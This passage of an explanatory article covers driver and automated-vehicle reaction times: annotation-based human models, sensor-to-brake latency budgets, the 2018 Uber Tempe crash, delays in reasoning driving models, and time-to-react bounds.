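The annotators follow written rules for what counts as surprising. A brake light is unsurprising if the driver can see a junction or a queue ahead, or if the road slopes down steeply enough to require braking. Deceleration above 3 m/s² is surprising even where some slowing is normal.

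The same steps give a start time in cases that otherwise lack one. When a car drifts into the lane, the evidence starts when the car begins to move sideways and ends when it crosses the lane marking. For the car on the side road, the evidence starts when that car could no longer stop short of the lane without braking harder than 3 m/s². At 50 km/h, a car needs 32 metres to stop at that rate, so the clock starts about 2.3 seconds before it enters the lane, even if the driver could see it earlier. Engström and colleagues estimate that about thirty such scenarios cover most real events.

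### A formula from 36 events

The team fitted the model to rear-end events from SHRP 2. They randomly selected 104 of them and examined 60 before stopping, because the annotation was laborious. They then excluded five events in which the driver never responded, 14 in which the driver looked away, one with a drowsy driver and four with technical problems. That left 36 events, of which at most three were crashes. The best-fitting line was:

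reaction time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time

If the evidence becomes conclusive at once, the predicted reaction time is 0.63 seconds. Each additional second the evidence takes to become conclusive adds just under half a second.

To test the formula on new data, the team applied it to the four simulator studies that Markkula and colleagues had used. In all four, a car ahead braked unexpectedly.

| Time gap to the car ahead | Its deceleration | Ramp-up time | Average reaction time | Predicted |
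|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 s | 5.9 m/s² | 0.7 s | 1.04 s | 0.94 s |
| 1.5 s (truck drivers) | 3.4 m/s² | 2.9 s | 1.82 s | 2.02 s |
| 1.5 s | 5.0 m/s² | 2.6 s | 2.18 s | 1.87 s |
| 2.5 s | 5.4 m/s² | 3.6 s | 3.16 s | 2.36 s |

The formula explained 62% of the differences between the averages, somewhat less than looming alone did. It predicted the averages much better than Green's fixed 1.25 seconds for brake lights, which is close to the first average but almost 2 seconds below the last. However, the formula put the two middle studies in the wrong order and was off by 0.8 seconds for the slowest. Three of the four ramp-up times were also longer than 2.2 seconds, the longest in the data the formula was based on.

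Individual reaction times are harder to predict than averages. Among the 36 events, the correlation between ramp-up time and reaction time was 0.55, so the formula accounts for only about 30% of the variation. Some of the rest comes from differences in drivers and conditions that the model omits, such as age, fatigue and darkness, and some comes from the annotation.

Two annotators marked each event and discussed any disagreement of 0.3 seconds or more. When they differed by less, the first annotator chose the final value after considering the second's. An error of almost 0.3 seconds could therefore remain, nearly half the shortest reaction time the formula can give. The annotators also knew that each event had ended in a crash or near-crash, which could make the other vehicle's behaviour seem more surprising than it was to the driver.

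The second mark depends on a limit of 0.05 radians per second, which Engström and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary and chose partly because it gave a good fit. For any ramp-up longer than about 1.2 seconds, the formula predicts that the driver brakes before the evidence is conclusive. Braking slows the looming, so annotators then have to estimate how it would have continued without braking, as they did in five of the 36 events.

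The two approaches can also give different results. In the earlier example of the slow car, Markkula's threshold implies that an attentive driver will probably brake with 40 to 50 metres left. The Waymo rules start the clock at 60 metres, when the growth reaches 0.005 radians per second, and give a ramp-up time of 4.1 seconds. The formula then predicts braking at about 34 metres, at least half a second later than Markkula's threshold implies. That ramp-up time is nearly twice the longest in the 36 events, so the formula is least reliable for hazards that develop slowly, which are also the hardest to time.

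### Replacing the annotators with software

*Automated Brake Onset Detection in Naturalistic Driving Data* (Liu, Engström and Markkula, 2025) describes an algorithm that finds when a vehicle starts to brake by fitting straight lines to its acceleration, without data from the pedals. The algorithm also outputs how well the lines fit, as a measure of confidence. Liu et al. checked it against human annotation in events with human drivers and with automated vehicles, so researchers can mark the end of the reaction time in the same way for both.

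Starting the clock automatically is harder, because the software needs a prediction of what will happen. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) used a neural network trained on real traffic to predict where a vehicle would be a second or two later. One of its measures of surprise compares the probability of the vehicle's actual position with that of the most likely position. If the network gave the most likely position a probability of 60% and the actual one 3%, the surprise is the natural logarithm of 60/3, or about 3.0. If the vehicle is in the most likely position, the surprise is zero.

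They demonstrated their measures on only two events, a sudden cut-in and an abrupt stop. With one measure, the surprise began earlier when they used older predictions as the baseline, so the start of the clock still depended on a setting a person had chosen. The software must also ignore surprises that do not matter to the driver, such as a pedestrian running across a nearby park, a problem they left open.

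Engström and colleagues used a similar network to automate their method. Surprise accumulates over time, with leakage and random noise, and the simulated driver responds when the total reaches a threshold. They demonstrated this on a single cut-in and set the model's parameters using reaction times from the manual method, so the model still depends on the annotators' judgements.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea into a simulated driver that also chooses between braking and steering. In one run, a car 1.5 seconds ahead braked hard. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise to change plan, and 0.2 seconds to move a foot between the pedals, for a reaction time of 1.4 seconds. Without the accumulation, the simulated driver's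 reaction times were far shorter than those of real drivers.

The researchers adjusted the model by hand to fit two scenarios and then tested it on a third, in which a car turned right into the driver's path. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those in a Canadian simulator study, although the human drivers' times varied more. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to the original scenarios, because the model had not been adjusted to the new data. The model was less accurate when an oncoming car only partly entered the lane, typically steering at least half a second later than people did.

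*Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (2025) estimates how much road users would have had to change course if, for instance, a vehicle had suddenly braked. This estimate can help in choosing test scenarios, but it does not measure reaction time. *AgenticConflictLens* (2026) finds conflicts in long traffic videos and marks the start of each at the first visible conflict movement or response. If the software detects the response first, the clock starts at the response, which is where the reaction time should end.

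### When someone needs one number

Drivers wait before reacting in emergencies, as they do in ordinary traffic. In *Looking for an out*, Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) studied how people avoid collisions in a simulator, including when an oncoming car steered towards their lane. Most reaction times in that scenario were between 3.5 and 4.5 seconds, measured from when the car began to turn. The car's path was still uncertain, and an early swerve could have put the drivers in its way.

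Muttart, Dinakar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts*, found the same waiting in simulators and recorded traffic. When an oncoming car crossed the centre line 2.5 seconds before impact, drivers braked about 1.0 second before impact. When it crossed or first came into view about 3.5 seconds before impact, they braked about 1.3 seconds before. The reaction times are 1.5 and 2.2 seconds if counted from the start of the threat, but the moments of braking differ by only 0.3 seconds if counted back from impact. Waiting was associated with avoiding a collision when the oncoming driver steered back in time.

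Counting back from impact gives a steadier number in some situations. Erazo and Campbell showed 20 people recordings of a simulated drive and asked them to brake when they saw a need. When a car entered from the side, people braked at a similar time before impact on average, whether the car had started from rest or approached at a steady speed. This was not true of oncoming cars that turned left across the driver's path, so this number also depends on the type of conflict.

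Markkula and colleagues propose expressing the time a driver takes to brake as a fraction of the time available, rather than in seconds. The available time runs from when the driver first sees an inverse tau of 0.2 to when the vehicles would otherwise collide. A driver who brakes after 1 second with 4 available has used a quarter of the time, as has one who brakes after half a second with 2 available. The fraction varied little with urgency, so a single distribution can describe both slow and fast emergencies for drivers who were watching, and another can do the same for drivers who had looked away.

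A reaction time is useful if its source states when the clock started and how quickly the hazard developed. Without that information, comparisons between drivers and computers can mislead. A human reaction time of 1.5 seconds may include time before the danger was recognisable, whereas an automated vehicle's system latency does not. Comparing them can overstate the computer's advantage, because software also cannot tell a lane change from ordinary weaving until the drifting car has moved far enough.

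## How long does an automated vehicle take to react?

An automated vehicle's reaction time is the sum of many smaller delays, from the wait for the sensor's next scan to the lag before the brakes start to work. Amaritei, Blackadder and colleagues (2026), in *(hu)Man vs. Machine*, measured 277 milliseconds from sensors to controls for a driverless student racing car, which only has to find coloured cones beside a track. He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured an average of 522 milliseconds from perception to the driving decision on a full-size Level 4 vehicle. That average doesn't include the brakes.

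### From the sensor to the decision

Sensors measure the road at intervals. The lidar on He and Shi's vehicle measured distances with laser pulses and scanned the surroundings ten times a second. If a pedestrian steps out just after the laser has swept past, it takes almost 0.1 seconds to return. The lidar also delivers each scan as one block of data, so a measurement from the start of a scan is delayed by up to another 0.1 seconds until the scan is complete. The vehicle's cameras were faster, producing a new image every 8 to 24 milliseconds.

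The data then pass through separate programs for detection, positioning, prediction and planning, which send each other messages. For each message, the software converts the data to a standard format, copies them and converts them back. On He and Shi's vehicle, these steps took 369 of the 522 milliseconds, more than twice as long as all the actual computing.

He and Shi replaced the messages with memory that all the programs could read, where each new scan or image overwrote an old one instead of joining a queue. The average reaction time fell to 290 milliseconds, which shortens an emergency stop from 64 km/h by 4.1 metres. If the computing still took about 150 milliseconds, moving data took the other 140.

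After the decision to brake, the vehicle's computer sends the brake command and the brake force builds up. Green's figure of 0.3 seconds for this build-up applies whether a person or a computer is driving.

### Average and worst case

The budget below is for a pedestrian who steps in front of a vehicle like He and Shi's, with the faster data transfer. The averages for data transfer and computing come from their measurements, and the scan times follow from the lidar's ten scans a second. The other values are illustrative assumptions, including one extra scan to confirm the detection and a controller that runs every 0.05 seconds.

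| Stage | Average | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until the laser reaches the pedestrian | 0.05 s | 0.10 s |
| Rest of the scan | 0.05 s | 0.10 s |
| Data transfer between programs | 0.14 s | 0.25 s |
| Detection, prediction and planning | 0.15 s | 0.25 s |
| Confirmation by further scans | 0.10 s | 0.20 s |
| Control and brake command | 0.03 s | 0.05 s |
| Total before braking starts | 0.52 s | 0.95 s |

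System latency is measured from when light reaches the sensor, so it excludes the first row. It averages 0.47 seconds and is 0.85 seconds in the slow case. The delay that affects the pedestrian is the full total, including the first row.

In the opening example, where a car is travelling at 50 km/h with a pedestrian 25 metres ahead, the time-to-react was 0.8 seconds. The car stops 4 metres short with the average delay, but hits the pedestrian at 19 km/h in the slow case. If the brakes need another 0.3 seconds, the car hits the pedestrian in both cases, at walking pace with the average delay and at 33 km/h in the slow case.

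The programs will rarely all be at their slowest at the same time, so adding up their slowest times overstates the delay in most emergencies. But a crowded or fast-changing scene can slow several of them at once, so their delays are not independent. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024), a safety analysis of a trajectory planner, lists suddenly appearing obstacles among the events that could make the planner exceed its allowed computing time. The vehicle may therefore take longest to react in the most urgent situations.

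### Measuring from inside and outside

Engineers can measure latency from inside the vehicle by recording when data enter and leave each program. *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that does this with trace points in ROS 2, the messaging software that connects the programs in many research vehicles. Engineers can then see which stages are slow, but converting the recorded data takes long enough to delay debugging.

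The age of the data also matters, because a planner may respond within 30 milliseconds but use a detection that is already half a second old. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reviews measurement tools for Autoware, the open-source driving software on He and Shi's vehicle. Several of them time the whole path through the programs, and one, TILDE, also tracks the age of the data behind each message.

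Timestamps leave out the start and end of the reaction. On He and Shi's vehicle, the sensor software added the timestamp just before sending the data, rather than when the laser pulse returned. The measurement stopped at the decision, so it excluded the time the controller and brakes took to respond.

Benchmarks can leave out even more. *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) timed a simulated version of Autoware from the lidar data to the program that estimates collisions. The time was always under 100 milliseconds, and better scheduling kept it under 25. These figures are far below the real vehicle's 522 milliseconds, mainly because the benchmark covers a shorter path and uses a simulated workload.

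A test engineer can measure a vehicle's reaction time from outside by moving a dummy pedestrian into its view and recording the exact moment. A separate instrument on the same clock records when the vehicle first slows down. The delay between the two times includes every stage, even those the manufacturer keeps secret, but does not show which stage was slow. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) applies a similar method to remote driving, using synchronised hardware to measure the total delay and the separate delays on the sensor and actuator sides.

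An outside test needs many repetitions, with the dummy appearing at different points in the scan, because one trial could be up to 0.1 seconds faster than the next by chance. As with human drivers, the result also depends on how much slowing counts as a response. If the deceleration grows by 5 m/s² every second, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 m/s² adds 0.1 seconds to the measured time. A dummy in plain view on a clear day is also easier to detect than a person half hidden by a parked van.

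### Why a chip's speed is not a reaction time

Developers often publish the time that one program or model needs on a particular processor. For example, *REACT* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a latency of under 50 milliseconds for software that assesses risks and chooses an avoidance manoeuvre. That software can start only after other programs have found the road users and measured their speeds, and the vehicle responds only after the brakes have received the command.

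*LiteVLA-H* (2026), which describes a model for steering drones, is unusually clear about what its timing leaves out: camera exposure, data transport, the flight controller's schedule, and the response of the motors and the airframe.

Computing takes 0.15 of the 0.52 seconds in the budget above. A processor twice as fast would halve the computing time but cut the total by only 0.075 seconds, or 14%.

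The same problem affects comparisons with people. Amaritei and colleagues compare their racing car's 277 milliseconds with 600 to 700 for typical drivers and about 330 for elite racing drivers who press a button when they see a signal. They conclude that the car is faster, but caution that computing delay and human reaction time may not be equivalent. The human figures include the time taken to move a hand or foot, while the car's figure is for its software. The car's lead over the elite drivers is only about 50 milliseconds, and its brakes could take at least that long to respond.

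### How many scans before braking?

Detection software sometimes reports a pedestrian who does not exist, for example because of a reflection. Braking hard in response to a false detection is dangerous. Conrad and Schildbach count sudden braking in front of a vehicle following closely among the hazards of their planner. Many systems therefore wait to react until an object appears in several scans or images.

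Suppose the software scans ten times a second and reports a false pedestrian in one scan out of a thousand. A vehicle that braked after a single detection would brake needlessly about every 100 seconds. If it required two detections in a row, and the errors were independent, it would brake needlessly about once in 28 hours of driving. With three in a row, it would do so about once in three years of driving. Each additional scan adds 0.1 seconds to the reaction time, in which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres.

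In practice, the gain is smaller because errors tend to persist. A reflection that causes a false detection in one scan will probably cause another in the next. The added delay can also exceed 0.1 seconds, because the software sometimes misses real pedestrians. If it detects a real pedestrian in nine scans out of ten, it needs an average of 1.1 scans for one detection but 2.3 for two in a row.

A faster sensor shortens the time each confirmation takes. The vehicle can also respond in steps. The software of Huang and colleagues slows the vehicle gently when the risk is lower and brakes hard or swerves only when it is higher, so the vehicle loses some speed while the software is still gathering evidence. They report no false alarms and no missed hazards in four kinds of dangerous scenario. That is encouraging, but false alarms matter most over long stretches of ordinary driving, which such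 tests do not cover.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

Uber built a one-second confirmation delay into its test vehicles. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of them struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the vehicle's data.

| Time before impact | Event |
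|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 s | The software sees an unknown object partly in the car's path and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | The software predicts a bicycle fully in the car's path and suppresses braking |
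| 0.2 s | The suppression ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 s | The human operator starts to steer |

Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the delay applied whenever avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres.

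The operator was supposed to be the main protection in an emergency, but the vehicle did not alert her when the suppression began. She had been looking down, where her phone was streaming a television show, until about a second before the impact. If the software still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits after the suppression, it did not brake hard to reduce its severity. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

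The NTSB's data allow a rough estimate of how the suppression affected the impact speed. When the suppression began, the car was travelling at 70 km/h and was about 22 metres from the pedestrian. If it had braked at 7 m/s² from then on, after 0.3 seconds for the brakes to respond, it would have hit her at about 43 km/h. But Uber's software also limited how quickly the braking could increase to 5 m/s³, so reaching 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds. Under that limit, the car would have hit her at about 56 km/h even without the suppression.

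The larger delay came earlier. To stop in time at 7 m/s², again allowing 0.3 seconds for the brakes, the car had to begin braking about 1.7 seconds before impact. By then its sensors had been detecting the woman for almost 4 seconds. Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

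Uber's vehicle took 5.4 seconds from first detection to planning to slow down, but only 1 second from when the software recognised the emergency. Neither figure measures its computer's speed. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even if a collision is unavoidable.

### A planner that keeps its first four steps

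A vehicle can also react later because its designers want it to drive smoothly. The planner that Conrad and Schildbach analysed is for German motorways at up to 130 km/h. It calculates a new 6-second trajectory every 50 milliseconds, and another program, the tracking controller, steers the car along it. If both programs correct every small deviation, their corrections can conflict and make the car oscillate or even become unstable.

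One solution is to leave the first four steps of the previous trajectory unchanged and recalculate only what follows. The car therefore stays on its old plan for 200 milliseconds, regardless of new data. At 130 km/h, it travels 7.2 metres in that time.

The fixed steps also give the planner more time in difficult situations. It normally has 30 milliseconds to compute each trajectory, but it can take up to 180 because the car still has a valid plan to follow. The 200 milliseconds already include this computing time.

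Conrad and Schildbach acknowledge that their change makes the planner slower to react. They consider 200 milliseconds sufficient for ordinary traffic because an average human driver needs 600 to 1,000. But the human figure covers everything from seeing the hazard to responding, while the 200 milliseconds begin when the planner receives a finished description of the scene. They exclude the time taken by the sensors and detection software beforehand and by the brakes afterward. A fair comparison would use the delay of the whole vehicle, which could be two or three times as long.

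Their paper is a design study, and they recommend extensive simulations as future work. The trade-off is sound, since an unstable car is dangerous however quickly it reacts. The number of steps to fix depends on how much delay the rest of the vehicle has.

### Models that reason before they act

Some newer systems replace most of the separate programs with one large neural network. It takes in camera images, generates a short explanation, such as that the car is slowing down because a pedestrian is crossing, and then produces a trajectory. Generating the explanation can improve the driving, but it delays the trajectory.

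*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes such a model and reports that it drove a test car through city traffic without human intervention. On an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a workstation processor, the model took 99 milliseconds to produce a trajectory, including 70 milliseconds to write the explanation. A version without reasoning took 29 milliseconds. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, the reasoning version left the road in 11% of cases, compared with 17% for the version without reasoning.

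Outside researchers measured much longer times for NVIDIA's released versions. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports 717 milliseconds for Alpamayo 1.5 on an RTX PRO 6000. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports about 4 seconds for Alpamayo 1 on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer.

Differences in processors explain part of this range, but NVIDIA and Li and colleagues used similar ones. NVIDIA's model generated about 570 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, ten times as many as in Li and colleagues' test. It may have been faster because it was smaller. NVIDIA's paper covers versions with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, while the released Alpamayo 1.5 has 10 billion. The released versions also process images from four cameras, while NVIDIA's paper mostly used two.

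The delay also depends on how many tokens the model writes. On the DGX Spark, each token took about 0.1 seconds. Jeon and colleagues usually saw between 11 and 20 tokens, which take 1.1 to 2.0 seconds, and never saw more than 20. But the software permits up to 256, which would take 25 seconds, so a designer who needs a guaranteed reaction time would have to lower that limit, which might weaken the model's reasoning.

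Other large driving models have similar delays. *MindDrive* (2025) and *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026), which presents the model GroundAct, both used an A100, a data-centre processor. *Trailblazer-F* (2026) is more relevant to real cars because it tested two models, SimWAM and DriveWAM, on an in-vehicle computer, the Jetson AGX Orin.

| Model | Processor | Time per trajectory | After optimisation |
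|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1 (NVIDIA's measurement) | RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell | 0.10 s | |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | RTX PRO 6000 | 0.72 s | 0.15 s |
| Alpamayo 1 | DGX Spark | about 4 s | |
| MindDrive | A100 | 0.54 s | |
| GroundAct | A100 | 1.10 s | |
| SimWAM | Jetson AGX Orin | 1.71 s | 0.87 s |
| DriveWAM | Jetson AGX Orin | 5.11 s | 3.73 s |

Li and colleagues achieved the largest improvement by not processing the same images twice. In each cycle, three of every four images are already in the model's memory from the previous cycle, so their version processes only the new one. A small helper model also drafts several words of the explanation at a time for the large model to check. The accuracy of the predicted trajectories hardly changed.

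These times cover only the model, and they apply only if it starts calculating when the hazard appears. If each calculation begins when the last one ends, a pedestrian who steps out just after the model has taken in its images will not be in its input until the next calculation. At 717 milliseconds per calculation, the delay averages almost 1.1 seconds and is 1.4 seconds at worst, not counting delays from the sensors and brakes.

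### How much delay can the driving tolerate?

Two groups added artificial delays to driving models in simulators. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), with delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the models completed at least 92% of their routes. Performance fell sharply at around 150 milliseconds. At 200 milliseconds, the models completed at most 8% of the routes, and at least 83% of the runs ended in a collision.

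The model in *SWIFT* (2026) tolerated longer delays. Its driving score was 76 with a delay of 100 milliseconds, 50 with 500 and 11 with 1,000. The different results suggest that the longest tolerable delay depends on the model and the test. The SWIFT test also combined delay with infrequent decisions. With a delay of one second, the model made only one decision per second, and the simulated car held the same steering and brake commands in between. Holding commands this way was enough to cause failures in *Beyond Planning*.

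Developers therefore often run a slow model and a fast one side by side. GroundAct suggests planning about once a second, with a faster controller carrying out the plan. *AutoMoT* (2026) updates its reasoning less often than its actions, which cuts the time per action from 117 to 37 milliseconds. SWIFT's fast part responds in 110 milliseconds, using new images and an understanding of the scene that takes 942 milliseconds to update.

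The reaction time of such a system depends on whether the fast part can detect a pedestrian and brake without the slow part. If it can, the slow part adds no delay. If it brakes only for hazards the slow part has already identified, a pedestrian who appears just after the slow part begins an update may go unnoticed for almost 1.9 seconds. In that case, the 37 or 110 milliseconds measure how often the car adjusts its controls, not how quickly it reacts to something new.

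## How much time does a traffic situation leave?

In the opening example, the time-to-react was 0.8 seconds, assuming the car could only brake. A car that can also swerve or accelerate may have more time.

### The last moment to brake, steer or accelerate

The time available to avoid a collision depends on the manoeuvre. Westhofen and colleagues define the time to manoeuvre as the longest a vehicle can wait before starting a given manoeuvre and still avoid the collision. It is called the time to brake for braking, the time to steer for swerving, and the time to kickdown for accelerating away. Kickdown is the downshift an automatic gearbox makes when the driver floors the accelerator. If a manoeuvre cannot avoid the collision even when started immediately, its value is minus infinity.

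Time-to-react is the largest of the three, because a driver needs only one way out:

time-to-react = max(time to brake, time to steer, time to kickdown)

Accelerating can't prevent a collision with an obstacle straight ahead, but it can help a car crossing a junction get out of the way of another approaching from the side. Suppose the other car will arrive in 3 seconds, when the rear of the crossing car will still be 2 metres short of clearing the other car's path. Accelerating at 3 m/s² gains those 2 metres in 1.2 seconds, so the driver can wait 1.8 seconds before acting. This wait is the time to kickdown. According to *Criticality Metrics*, the online catalogue accompanying the review by Westhofen and colleagues, this manoeuvre is not always possible in practice. The catalogue lists no studies of how well time to kickdown works by itself.

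### A stationary obstacle three seconds away

For a stationary obstacle, both of the other deadlines follow from the time to collision, TTC. A car at speed v is v·TTC metres from the obstacle and needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. It can cover the rest of the distance at full speed, and dividing that distance by v gives:

time to brake = TTC − v/(2a)

To steer around the obstacle, the car must move w metres sideways. With a constant sideways acceleration a_y, it moves ½·a_y·T² metres in T seconds, so the sidestep takes √(2w/a_y) seconds:

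time to steer = TTC − √(2w/a_y)

Speed appears only in the first formula, because a faster car needs longer to stop but a sidestep takes the same time at any speed. The table shows the results for a time to collision of 3 seconds, braking at 7 m/s² and a 2-metre sidestep at 5 m/s².

| Speed | Distance to obstacle | Time to brake | Time to steer | Time-to-react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 42 m | 2.0 s | 2.1 s | 2.1 s |
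| 110 km/h | 92 m | 0.8 s | 2.1 s | 2.1 s |

The two deadlines coincide at about 45 km/h. Below that speed braking can start later, and above it steering can.

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an automated vehicle reacts in 0.3 seconds, which is shorter than the half-second that He and Shi originally measured. Green's estimate for a surprised driver is much longer, at 1.5 seconds. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), which grades automated vehicles, also uses 1.5 seconds as the boundary between a good and a slow reaction.

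At 50 km/h, the computer can brake in time with 1.7 seconds to spare, and the person with 0.5. At 110 km/h, the computer still has half a second to spare, but a person who only brakes hits the obstacle at 62 km/h. That person could swerve instead, with 0.6 seconds to spare. Drivers seldom prefer to steer, according to *Criticality Metrics*, although 42 of the 116 drivers in Lerner's barrel test swerved without braking.

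Kaul and colleagues instead calculate how hard a vehicle must brake or swerve once it has reacted. For a stationary obstacle and a reaction time t, their formulas reduce to v/(2(TTC − t)) for braking and 2w/(TTC − t)² for swerving.

| Speed | Reaction time | Braking needed | Sideways acceleration needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 0.3 s | 2.6 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² |
| 50 km/h | 1.5 s | 4.6 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |
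| 110 km/h | 0.3 s | 5.7 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² |
| 110 km/h | 1.5 s | 10.2 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

The last braking figure in the table is above the 10 m/s² that Kaul and colleagues treat as a car's physical limit. At 50 km/h, the collision is still avoidable, but the extra 1.2 seconds of reaction time mean the car has to brake firmly instead of gently, which matters to anyone following close behind.

If the obstacle is moving away, the closing speed replaces v in the braking formula. A car at 110 km/h that is 3 seconds from hitting a lorry travelling at 80 km/h has 2.4 seconds before it must brake, compared with 0.8 seconds if it were 3 seconds from hitting a stationary obstacle.

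### What the example leaves out

The example assumes good grip. On a slippery road where the tyres allow only 3 m/s² of acceleration in any direction, the time to brake at 50 km/h falls from 2.0 to 0.7 seconds. At 110 km/h, the car should have started braking 2.1 seconds earlier. The time to steer falls only to 1.8 seconds, because the sidestep time depends on the square root of the grip.

Braking and steering also draw on the same tyre grip. Braking at 7 m/s² while accelerating sideways at 5 m/s² takes a combined 8.6 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road. A milder combination can still avoid a collision when braking alone would not. In *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), Schumann and colleagues' simulated driver usually only braked when travelling at 54 km/h with a 1.5-second gap to the car ahead. At 90 km/h with a 1-second gap, it braked and steered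 towards the opposite lane.

The sidestep is idealised. When the car has moved 2 metres, it is travelling sideways at 4.5 metres per second, and stopping that sideways movement at the same rate takes another 2 metres. The whole movement is 4 metres wide, which is more than a typical lane, so the next lane must be free, with some room beyond it. A real car also cannot reach its full sideways acceleration instantly. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) describes an experiment by Soudbakhsh, Eskandarian and Moreau in which a driver's first turn of the wheel triggered an automatic swerve. The swerve lasted 1.13 seconds on average, compared with 0.9 seconds in the example.

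*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) puts the time to collision required for an ordinary swerve at roughly 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. A controlled drift, in which the car slides sideways on purpose, requires 0.3 to 1.0 seconds. It is harder to carry out but can work in a tighter space. With less time than that, the car may only be able to turn a head-on impact into a glancing one.

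In the opening example, swerving instead of braking would give the vehicle only 0.1 seconds more before it had to act. The pedestrian was 1.8 seconds away, so the vehicle would have to start steering around a 2-metre obstacle within 0.9 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds for braking.

### Proving that it is too late

A car can avoid a collision in far more than three ways. For instance, it could brake briefly and then swerve, or do both gently at once. Any list of manoeuvres may omit the one that can start latest, so the latest start time among those listed is only a lower bound on the true time-to-react.

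Söntges and colleagues calculate an upper bound instead. They use the car's reachable set, which contains every position and speed the car could have at a given moment without having collided on the way. The method has five steps:

1. Pick a moment on the car's current trajectory, before the predicted collision.
2. Work out every position and speed the car could have 0.1 seconds later, with any mix of braking, accelerating and steering.
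3. Remove those in which the car would touch an obstacle or enter a stretch of road that another vehicle could occupy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the end of a 3-second horizon. If nothing is left, the car cannot escape from the chosen moment.
5. Search for the earliest moment with no escape.

The search is quick because a car that cannot escape at one moment cannot escape at a later one either. Each check therefore rules out about half of the remaining moments.

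An exact reachable set would take too long to compute, so Söntges and colleagues use a simplification that can only make the set larger. They model the car as a disc that can accelerate at up to 10 m/s² in any direction without first turning its wheels. If this model car has no escape, a real car has none either, so the upper bound can be used to prove that it is too late to react. It cannot be used to prove that there is still time, because a real car may be unable to follow the model car's escape path. To prove that, the software has to find a trajectory the real car can drive.

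Söntges and colleagues tested how close their bound is by searching for the latest escape trajectory that the same model car could follow.

| Situation | Speed | Latest escape found | No escape from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle on a rural road | 72 km/h | 0.7 s | 0.8 s |
| Left turn across an oncoming vehicle | 25 km/h | 1.0 s | 1.1 s |
| Driving straight on at a T-junction with three other road users | 50 km/h | 0.3 s | 0.5 s |

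The true value for the model car lies between the last two columns, so the bound is at most 0.2 seconds too high in these three cases. The error could be larger for a real car with less grip. At the T-junction, an escape that began at 0.4 seconds would already have needed an acceleration of 10.9 m/s².

"No escape" is also a weaker claim when other vehicles are moving, because the method rules out every stretch of road they could legally occupy, and they will use only some of it. A car that has passed the bound at the T-junction has no manoeuvre that is guaranteed to be safe for everything the others could legally do, but it might still avoid a collision.

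Each check took up to 86 milliseconds, and about 1 millisecond or less once no escape remained. Predicting where one other road user could go took about 30 milliseconds, so predicting for the three at the T-junction one after another would take about 90 milliseconds, nearly a third of the 0.3 seconds available. The escape only has to last until the end of the 3 seconds. Söntges and colleagues hope to remove this limit by requiring the escape to end in a state that remains safe indefinitely.

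*CommonRoad-CriMe* (Lin and Althoff, 2023), a free software toolbox, provides both bounds, so developers can bracket the true value. Lin and Althoff call the upper bound "worst-time-to-react", although it is the more optimistic of the two. The calculations leave out the vehicle's own reaction time, so users must subtract it.

### When should the car intervene?

Which bound to use depends on who is driving. An emergency braking system in an ordinary car should not override a driver who could still escape, so it can wait until the upper bound shows that no escape is left, although by then it can only reduce the force of the crash. An automated vehicle has to act while it still has an escape it can carry out, so it should use the lower bound minus its own latency.

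In practice, developers set a threshold. *Criticality Metrics* lists a time to brake of 0.4 seconds as a trigger for a manoeuvre that minimises risk, and 1 second as the threshold for calling a situation critical. For time to steer, it lists 0.47 seconds as the threshold for calling a situation critical, and 1 second as a value used in testing automated driving functions.

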